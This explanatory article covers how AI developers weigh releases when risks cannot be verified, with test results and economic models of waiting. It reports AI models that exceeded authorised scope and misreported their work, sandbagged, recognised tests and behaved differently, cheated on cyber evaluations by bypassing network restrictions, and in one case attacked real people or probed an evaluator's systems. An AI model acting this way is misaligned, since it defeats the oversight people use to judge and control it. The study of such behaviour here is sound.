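# How AI developers decide whether to release a model when its risks cannot be verified

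## What is a high-variance release decision?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced AI model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what its users had authorised (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

Every company that builds such models faces this kind of choice. It can release a new model to people outside the company and gain the revenue and whatever good the model does. Or it can move more slowly and give up part of that gain, by testing more, strengthening safeguards (measures that limit harm, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests), or giving access to only a few chosen users. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI followed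 with an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later.

A release decision is high-variance when its possible outcomes differ widely, whatever their average. For example, a model that can find unknown flaws in software may help the software's owners fix them, and may help criminals exploit them first. The developer usually has to decide before it knows which effect will be larger. No single body of work goes by this name, but useful material comes from long-standing economic research on gambles, waiting and races, from safety testing of AI models, and from the short record of what companies have released or held back.

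### Forms of release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges the release options on a scale, from models that no outsider can access to models whose weights (the numbers learned in training and needed to run the model), code and data are all free to download. Four steps on that scale matter most for a developer that may want to reverse its decision.

| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back | Example |
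|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Staff | Everything, unless someone steals the weights | GPT-4, for about six months before launch |
| Limited release | Selected organisations or testers | Access, at any time | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Hosted access, through an app or a programming interface (API) | Anyone who signs up or pays | Access, for all users at once | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
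| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Nothing | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 |

Internal deployment, a company's own use of a model it has not released, can last weeks or months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of six weeks or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This is the easiest step to reverse because the company can stop at any time. But models in internal use often have access to the company's code, training systems and security controls, and a dishonest employee or the model itself could copy the weights out, after which the company would no longer control them. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), companies have become more open about public releases, but outsiders know little about how they decide on internal use.

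Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and had no plan for general sale, on the grounds that a tool able to find and exploit unknown flaws on its own would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI moved faster with GPT-6 Astra, giving it to selected organisations first, with paying customers to follow within days, but only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest cybersecurity capabilities. One model can therefore be at two stages of release at once, with different capabilities open to different people.

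If a model runs only on computers the developer controls, the developer can update or shut down every copy with little disruption. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends gradual release partly for this reason, and partly because a flaw that surfaces among a few users does less harm than the same flaw among millions. But shutting a model down does not undo what people have already done with it, so someone who used it to find a way into a hospital's network can still get in.

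Some changes to a hosted product are also harder to take back than others. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025), an economic model of how AI firms time their releases, separates cheap, easily reversed "patches" (a small retraining, a price change) from costly "pivots" to a new underlying model, which are harder to reverse. In the model, firms wait, patch, wait again and occasionally pivot. This pattern matches real releases at least loosely, although Buhai presents it as a theory whose predictions still need testing.

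In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open-weight releases one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Websites that host the files can delete them, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misusers. But anyone who already has a copy can keep it, retrain it to remove the safeguards, and ignore the developer's fixes. The developer also cannot see how people use these copies. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, conclude that tests before an open release should trigger an alarm at a lower level of capability than tests before a closed one, because no later safeguard will make up for a mistake.

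They don't consider openness a bad bet in itself. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims against an open model, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. The largest models take so much computing power and skill to run and retrain that the danger of deliberate misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. A developer can be more cautious by hosting a model first and publishing the weights only after months of watching how people use it.

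### The same average, a different spread

Suppose a developer can measure everything it cares about in a single unit: profit, benefit to users, harm to others. It has two options.

- The slow path yields 10 for certain.
- The fast path yields 20 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 80 with probability 0.1.

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the fast path that is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 18 − 8 = 10, the same as for the slow path. Variance is the average squared distance of the outcomes from the expected value, weighted the same way. The slow path's variance is zero because it always gives 10. The fast path's is 0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 90² = 90 + 810 = 900, and 90% of that comes from the bad outcome.

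Economists call the fast path a mean-preserving spread of the slow one, meaning that its outcomes have the same average but vary more widely. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) partly explains when this wider spread matters, though for companies that adopt AI rather than companies that build it. A firm that commits at once and cares only about the average gets the same value however wide the spread, but one that can wait or run a small trial does better as the spread widens, because it can drop out of the bad cases and keep the good ones. This advantage is the option value of waiting, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

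Variance also matters because some losses are unrecoverable. Over a thousand small bets, a player ends up with roughly the average result. When a single loss can end the game, the average is a poor guide, and each repeated bet adds to the chance of that loss. A developer that takes the fast path for seven models in a row, with an independent 10% chance of losing 80 each time, has a 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, chance of avoiding the loss altogether.

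In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who spent three years on safety teams at OpenAI, expects companies to face a series of such gambles as their models improve. He defines a "high risk decision" as one where there are reasonable arguments that some option carries a risk of disaster or worse. This is narrower than high variance because it covers only bad outcomes. He also proposes a margin for taking risks with other people's safety. Benefits only slightly greater than the harms would not justify the risk, but benefits perhaps ten times greater could, if the developer is confident that its estimates are not off by a factor of ten. The fast path has an expected gain of 18 and an expected loss of 8, a ratio of 2.25, so it would fail his test. The tenfold figure is a rule of thumb based only on the fear of miscalculation, which is reasonable here.

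### Odds that nobody can establish

The gamble above assumes the developer knows that the chance of disaster is 0.1. If the chance is instead an unknown *p*, the expected value of the fast path is 20 − 100*p*, which equals the slow path's 10 only when *p* is exactly 0.1. Each percentage point added to *p* lowers the expected value by one unit. A developer that can say only that *p* is between 0.02 and 0.2 therefore knows only that the fast path's expected value is between 0 and 18, so it can't tell which path is better.

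Economists often use "risk" for known odds and "uncertainty" for odds that nobody can establish, following Frank Knight (1921). In AI safety, "risk" usually covers both. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, and describe the limits other industries set when they can quantify it. American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk unacceptable if a plant exposes a member of the public to more than a one in 10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below one in a million.

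Koessler and colleagues would like AI companies to have limits of this sort but advise against relying on them. In their example, a company that releases a model might accept a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon with its help. They judge current estimates of such numbers to be highly unreliable, and a firm limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. They recommend that companies decide mainly by capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Testers can measure a model's abilities more easily than its risk, but those abilities are only partial evidence about *p*, the quantity that matters.

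A developer can still write down 0.1 as its best guess, but a careful colleague could write down 0.02 from the same evidence, and the two estimates would lead to different decisions.

### What the developer does not know

Some of the doubt is about what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they behave in use. In one experiment they cite, language models retrained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go undetected until after release.

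Even perfect knowledge of the model's abilities would not show how people will misuse it. Users find routes that testers did not think of. Bengio and colleagues mention, for example, that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has gotten around a model's safety training. The harm also depends on what other people have access to. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a contest between attackers and defenders and compares releasing a model to both sides with giving it to defenders first, which leaves attackers one generation behind. When both sides get each new model, from GPT-4o up to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 while the defenders' overall welfare barely changes. The outcome of the contest depends on the gap between the two sides. However, the inputs come from a panel of language models acting as experts. Running the calculation 150 times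 for each release allows for disagreement within the panel but cannot correct a mistake that the whole panel shares.

The decision also depends on how close rivals are. If a competitor will release an equally capable model next month, holding back prevents little harm and loses the developer a good deal of business. If the competitor is a year behind, the developer loses little by waiting. Public benchmarks cover only released models, and the leading companies have stronger ones in-house. Saunders warns developers against speeding up because they assume, without checking, that a race is close.

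### What a developer cannot find out, and what it cannot prove

Bengio and colleagues separate gaps in scientific understanding from what they call information asymmetries. Because of the gaps, no one inside or outside the company can give a firm, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. The asymmetries affect only outsiders, because developers often don't disclose what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up during development or how the model did in internal tests. Some of their reasons are respectable, such as protecting trade secrets or the security of the model. Outsiders cannot fill in the missing information by building their own copy, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

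An unverifiable risk may be one whose size the developer cannot establish, or one that it has measured reasonably well but cannot prove to anyone else. Better tests help with the first kind. The second requires giving outsiders enough access to check, because otherwise a company that barely tested can publish the same reassurances as one that tested thoroughly. GPT-6.1 Astra involved both kinds. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's testers had seen the model carry on with work without asking permission and misreport what it had done. The public had to take the company's word for this. An outside tester with full access could have confirmed those lapses, but could not have established how often they would hurt someone once millions of people were using the model.

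## What can a developer learn about a model before releasing it?

Every test a developer runs before release shows what the model did for a limited number of testers. The developer has to estimate from these results what the model could do for its most skilled or most malicious future users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of that model, shows how Anthropic makes this estimate for chemical and biological weapons.

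### From test scores to a threshold

Anthropic first defines the levels of ability that would matter. A model reaches the level it calls CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Nobody can test either ability directly, so the company collects indirect evidence.

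Testers then choose which version of the model to test. The finished model refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal lowers its score just as an inability would. Anthropic therefore uses a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards for much of this work. Even that version refused, or did worse than it could, on a small share of the tasks. It also came from an earlier point in training than the released model.

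Automated tests are the easiest to repeat for each new model. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats scores above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions that include images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Anthropic plans to drop a genetic design test because it doubts that a good score means a design would work in a laboratory.

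In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. Anthropic had experts in biology and chemistry work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its uplift, meaning how much it improves a person's ability to do harm compared with other tools. A score of 0 meant the model offered nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, and 4 meant it offered the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The panel was too small to show whether the chemists' scores differed because of the model, the scenarios or how well each chemist questioned it.

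Anthropic had five teams of PhD-level biologists and language-model specialists spend 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The teams with a plant-disease specialist scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the other teams' plans. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

The developer then has to weigh this evidence against the definitions. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 ability as a precaution, as it had first done with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It acknowledged that it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model meets that threshold. It judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 because the model rarely has new ideas, has poor strategic judgement, and makes mistakes that take expertise to catch. It still restricted access to the model's more advanced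 biology skills. In June 2026, Anthropic had called its finding that the earlier Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

No single score would have settled whether the model had reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reviewed the system card for the next version and agreed that this version fell short of CB-2, but asked what higher number would have changed the company's mind. By then, 13 of 16 participants in one expert exercise and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model.

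People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a numerical threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of the pace of its own AI research. An outside estimate that thezvi cites, for an internal model of similar ability, put the speed-up at 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 refits, the estimate was 2 or more. A threshold stated in words can cover dangers that nobody has built a test for, but the company can decide what the words mean after it has seen the results.

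### Why a failed attempt does not rule an ability out

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can, by giving it better instructions, better tools, more attempts or more computing time. If a model does something even once without cheating, testers know it has the ability, but if it fails, they know only that what they tried was not enough.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before and after release, including on simulated cyberattacks. One simulation, The Last Ones, is a 32-step break-in to a company's network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports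 that about a month later, a newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved that simulation before, so a developer who stopped testing a month earlier would have recorded no successes on it.

The institute had also limited its tests of how long a task models can complete to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It has used up to 100 million tokens in experiments, and it expects recent models in particular to do better with more tokens. The published results therefore probably understate what the models can do.

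A developer can also miss a capability by testing it too few times. If a model succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts, ten test runs will all fail about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), but a user who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten failures in a row are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 26%. Even that limit applies only to the testers' method, and someone else may find a better one.

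A model could also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. To check for this, Anthropic had another model grade 500 transcripts from Mythos 5.1's automated biology tests and 300 from its cybersecurity tests, and none scored above 1 out of 10 for signs of it. Anthropic describes the audit as lightweight, and it would miss a model that underperformed without leaving any trace in its text.

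### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It matters most for tests of how a model behaves, such as whether it will attack a system it has no permission to access. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness may try to look harmless in a test and act differently afterwards, and that more capable models will probably hide this better.

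Models now very often consider that they might be in a test. Before release, UK AISI ran an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 through an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

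*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an Anthropic measure that comes closer to showing whether a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than only considering it. An AI investigator reads each transcript and uses tools to examine the tested model's internal states, and a judge model then gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

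*What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that the older Mythos Preview privately considered that it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with high autonomy, which matter most for this kind of risk. The gap between 29% and 96% is weak evidence that awareness is increasing, because the tests and measures differ. The rise from 32% to 43% is better evidence because it comes from a single measure.

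cheema's complaint is that Anthropic publishes how often awareness shaped a choice, and almost nothing about which way it pushed or how far. The direction is less obvious than it sounds. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that reason a lot about being in a test. They heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests had made them look worse than they were. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use. The test therefore remained useful for comparing models, even though it gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

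Awareness can also make a model's behaviour worse. In July 2026, during one of the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, but it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

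Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about why. The newer models may have learned better conduct in training, or they may have noticed they were being tested. Either would produce the same clean transcripts, so more transcripts of the same kind won't settle the disagreement.

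Developers can try to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI has new models continue real conversations with identifying details removed, but a simulated tool that gives inconsistent answers can still reveal the test. Developers can also look inside the model. Anthropic did this and found signs that an early version of Mythos 5.1 treated a long emotional-support conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading and the model handled the conversation well. Reading the reasoning a model writes out is becoming less dependable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

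### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks, before any testing, that there is a 20% chance its new model is dangerous. It has a test that catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and the test comes back clean. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that the model is dangerous all the same:

P(dangerous | clean) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.78 ≈ 7.7%

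Here 0.3 is the share of dangerous models the test misses, and 0.9 is the share of safe models it correctly clears. The clean result has cut the estimated risk by more than half.

Suppose the test catches only 30% of dangerous models because they often recognise it and behave well. After the same clean result, the probability that the model is dangerous is now 0.14 / 0.86, or 16.3%. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous.

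| Share of dangerous models that the test catches | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 7.7% |
| 30% | 140 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 16.3% |
| 10% | 180 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 20% |

In the last row, the test flags dangerous models no more often than safe ones, so a clean result gives the developer no evidence that the model is safe.

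The difference between 7.7% and 16.3% is large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose again that the fast path is worth 20 − 100*p* and the slow path is worth 10, and that a dangerous model always leads to the large loss. After the clean result, the fast path is worth 12.3 if the test catches 70% of dangerous models and 3.7 if it catches 30%. The slow path is better if the detection rate is below 60%. Most developers would struggle to tell whether their test meets that threshold, because measuring the detection rate requires a set of models already known to be dangerous.

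A developer that starts from 40% instead of 20% would still be at 18% after a clean result from the better test.

More tests help only if they miss different things. A second clean result from an equally good, independent test lowers the 7.7% to 2.7%. If both tests depend on the same weak instructions, or the model recognises both as tests, the second adds almost nothing. Anthropic's expert red-teaming and its automated CB-1 tests on Mythos 5.1 both relied largely on an earlier helpful-only version, so any weakness in that version affects both.

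### How much a model would help someone do harm

An uplift trial is the most direct way to find out what people could do with a model. Researchers randomly divide people into a group that can use AI models and a group that has only the internet, then compare how well each does on a task related to the harm being studied.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial of this kind in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus. Seventy-seven of them could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges, and the other 76 could not use AI. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five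 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

The trial could not have ruled out a sizeable effect, although the result looks like none. With only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the success rate to a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times. The group with AI was also further along at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of its members kept cells growing (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance). By pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

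The effect is much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

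The models often did better on their own than the novices using them, so the elicitation gap exists among users as well as testers. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that 40% of participants in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image, although the models could have used photographs to help troubleshoot an experiment. Users may get better at this with practice, in which case the trial's result would underestimate how much the models can help.

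Trials like this are also too slow for a company about to release a model. According to METR's account, by someone who helped run the laboratory trial, it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four leading models came out during the trial. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test that a developer can run before releasing a model. Ten people used the Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, a rival's model, to write a plan for a biological weapon, with no laboratory work. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and one participant was a significant outlier. The developer concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because nobody in the analysis worked without AI. A test against a rival's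 model instead shows whether a release would add to the existing danger, which is also useful to know.

METR suggests running careful trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the quick tests that companies can run on every model. Under this approach, a model might stay on sale for a few months before a trial shows that its safeguards are too weak. METR accepts this if the chance of misuse is low and the company can still tighten the safeguards. The approach is therefore unsuitable for open-weight models and for any model where a few months of misuse would be intolerable.

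Expert surveys are quicker. Researchers ask specialists, or "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, how likely a harm is and how much a model would change that likelihood. Their answers can cover threats that no ethical trial could test, but checks on them are rare. The laboratory trial was one such check. METR reports that the trial's result surprised most of the specialists and superforecasters, and that several of them lowered their risk estimates somewhat. This one result can't show that experts generally overestimate risk.

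Attack simulations such as The Last Ones let testers see whether the attack worked. They measure what a model can do when it runs the whole attack itself. A developer learns less from them about what a criminal gang would do with the same model, or which targets the gang would choose.

Rare misuse is hard to predict with any of these methods. Suppose one novice in 1,000 could do serious harm with a model but not without it. A trial with 77 people in its AI group has a 93% chance of including nobody like that, yet if 100,000 novices tried, about 100 would succeed. Trial participants also use only the models they are given, for the hours and the task that the researchers set. An attacker can change models, get help from other people, or wait for somebody to publish a tool that makes the model work better, which METR thinks could take months. Attackers may also be experts, and METR expects trials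 of expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

### Do tests exaggerate the danger?

Most of the problems described so far make a model look safer than it is. Some people think tests overstate risk more than they understate it, because real attackers face obstacles that tests leave out.

Tests may overstate how much a model would help an attacker. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In a laboratory test a few months later, leading models made no significant difference to how many novices completed the work. The novices also had a fully equipped laboratory with materials in stock and no reason to hide what they were doing, whereas an attacker would have to find the money, premises and supplies without attracting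 attention. Similarly, a simulated company used to test a model's hacking ability has no security staff looking for intruders unless the testers add them.

Tests can also overstate a model's abilities if it cheats. UK AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The models looked up answers online, got around network restrictions or guessed. UK AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum because its monitor may have missed some.

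But cheating can be worrying in its own right. The institute had set up one test wrongly, so no model could solve it. One model kept going anyway, writing and running code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. A developer couldn't use that score to judge the skill the test was meant to measure, but could learn a good deal from the attempt about how the model behaves when it gets stuck.

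The argument that tests exaggerate risk is stronger for biology than for cyberattacks. A biological attack needs a lot of physical work between the plan and the harm, while a cyberattack can happen entirely on computers, so a simulation leaves out less. Even in biology, some obstacles are shrinking. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' conversations with the models and finds that the models often gave wrong advice. Lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only thing that held the novices back. The trial can't show how many of them would have succeeded with good advice, which models from 2026 give more often.

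## When does it pay a single developer to wait?

A developer that still has doubts after its first round of tests can postpone the release and keep testing. The delay costs it revenue, and users go without the model's benefits in the meantime. Suppose for now that no rival is close behind. The developer then only has to judge whether it would learn enough in the extra time to justify the delay.

### What a delay can be worth

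Take the fast path again, with a gain of 20 if the model is safe, a loss of 80 if it is dangerous, and a 10% chance of danger. Before releasing, the developer can study the model for longer and shelve it if the study finds a danger. Call the chance of danger *p*, the share of dangerous models that the study catches *d*, the loss *L* and the cost of the delay *c*. If the study never raises a false alarm, then

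value of waiting = *p* × *d* × *L* − *c*

The study changes the outcome only if the model is dangerous and the study detects it, in which case the developer avoids losing *L*. A perfect study saves 0.1 × 1 × 80 = 8 on average, so it justifies any delay that costs less than 8. A study that detects half of dangerous models justifies any delay that costs less than 4.

False alarms reduce these figures. The test in the previous section, which caught 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones, would save 5.6 but lose 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8 through abandoned safe models, for a net value of 3.8. The figures rise if the developer can fix every danger it finds and then release, because it avoids the loss and also collects the gain. A perfect study is then worth 0.1 × (80 + 20) = 10. However, a fix can make the model worse in other ways. CBS News quotes OpenAI's Saachi Jain on a trade-off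 in GPT-6.1 Astra between staying within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult.

A developer must also decide when to stop studying a model. Suppose that each month of study costs 1 and finds 30% of the dangers that earlier months missed. The first month is worth 2.4 before subtracting its cost. If every earlier month found nothing, the second is worth 1.7, the third 1.2 and the fourth 0.9, which is less than it costs. The developer should therefore release after three months if they find nothing, although the model still has a 3.7% chance of being dangerous. If the model recognises the tests and behaves well in all of them, the 30% falls towards zero and even the first month is worth less than it costs.

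### The value of choosing later

Economists studied such choices long before AI developers faced them. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land when the benefits of preserving it are uncertain. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land can still develop it later.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version, with two periods and full knowledge arriving at the start of the second. Suppose that in the second period development will be worth 10, and preservation either 0 or 18 with equal odds. An owner who has to settle the matter today compares 10 with an average of 9, and develops. An owner who waits will take 10 in one case and 18 in the other, or 14 on average. The difference of 4 is the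 option value:

option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

Here E means the expected value. The result is never negative, because an owner who learns more can still do what they would have done without the new information. In this example, the owner should wait unless developing in the first period earns more than 4 extra.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) treats a company's decision to build a factory in a similar way. Suppose the factory costs 1,000 and would earn 100 this year and either 150 or 50 every year after that, with equal odds. At a discount rate of 10%, building now has an expected profit of 100, so a company using the usual calculation would build. A company that waits a year and builds only if earnings turn out to be high has an expected profit worth 295 today.

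Fisher shows that the two option values are formally the same and that neither depends on a dislike of risk. He adds that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. In the OECD's treatment of cost-benefit analysis, this value likewise requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather new information. A developer that delays for three months without testing anything or watching how similar models fare incurs *c* and gains nothing from waiting.

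Whether a release can be reversed matters just as much. Suppose the developer hosts the model and could withdraw it quickly enough to limit the loss to 20. A perfect study is then worth 0.1 × 20 = 2, compared with 8 when the loss is 80. The developer can't withdraw open weights, so the loss would be the full 80. With the same doubts about a model, the developer should therefore accept a much longer delay before publishing its weights than before offering it as a hosted service.

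### Can the developer learn without releasing?

The formula assumes that the developer learns during the delay. But some lessons may come only from use, and waiting would postpone those. Two economic models of AI adoption lead to opposite conclusions because they differ on this point.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster. If it does, some industries that have switched cannot go back, and the damage is proportional to the technology's productivity at that point. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. An industry should switch once its yearly gain from switching exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology after a disaster.

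In the paper's numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. When it does, half of the industries that have switched to the new technology can't switch back, and they suffer damage of one to five times their output. The chance that a disaster is coming falls to 8.4% after 20 years without one, and to 3.3% after 40. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, the formula implies that about 3% of industries would switch within 20 years, 29% within 30 and all of them after a little over 40.

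If the new technology grows at 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. When a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth, faster growth slows adoption, because it increases the damage and makes future benefits so large that a short delay loses little of their total value. With smaller damages, faster growth speeds adoption up.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about a new technology's danger at the same speed however many industries have adopted it. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also say that learning from early use might justify experiments in a few industries.

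Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption. His model has two periods and a regulator that chooses how widely people adopt AI in each. Under "lab learning", the regulator has a fixed chance of discovering a harm in the first period even if nobody uses the technology. Under "learning by doing", the chance equals the share of the economy that adopts AI, so if half the economy adopts it, the regulator discovers an existing harm half the time.

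Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the harm exists, a loss of 5 per period, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. Without learning, the regulator should adopt fully if the chance of harm is below 20% and not at all if it is higher. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period when the chance of harm is just below or just above that threshold. Its figures are calculated directly from Gans's payoffs because two formulas printed in his draft do not follow from them.

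| How the regulator learns | Can it reverse adoption? | Best adoption, 15% chance of harm | Best adoption, 22% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Either | 100% | 0% |
| From use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| From use | No | 73% | 44% |
| In the lab, which finds half of harms | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the lab, which finds half of harms | No | 0% | 0% |

When the regulator learns from use and can reverse course, it should adopt fully even at a 22% chance of harm. It expects to lose a little in the first period, but it finds out for certain whether the technology is harmful and can stop if it is. This is worthwhile up to a 32% chance of harm. When the regulator can learn in the lab instead and adoption is permanent, it should wait even at a 15% chance, where it would otherwise adopt fully. The disagreement is therefore about whether the evidence comes from use or from the lab, and how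 much that matters depends on whether adoption can be reversed.

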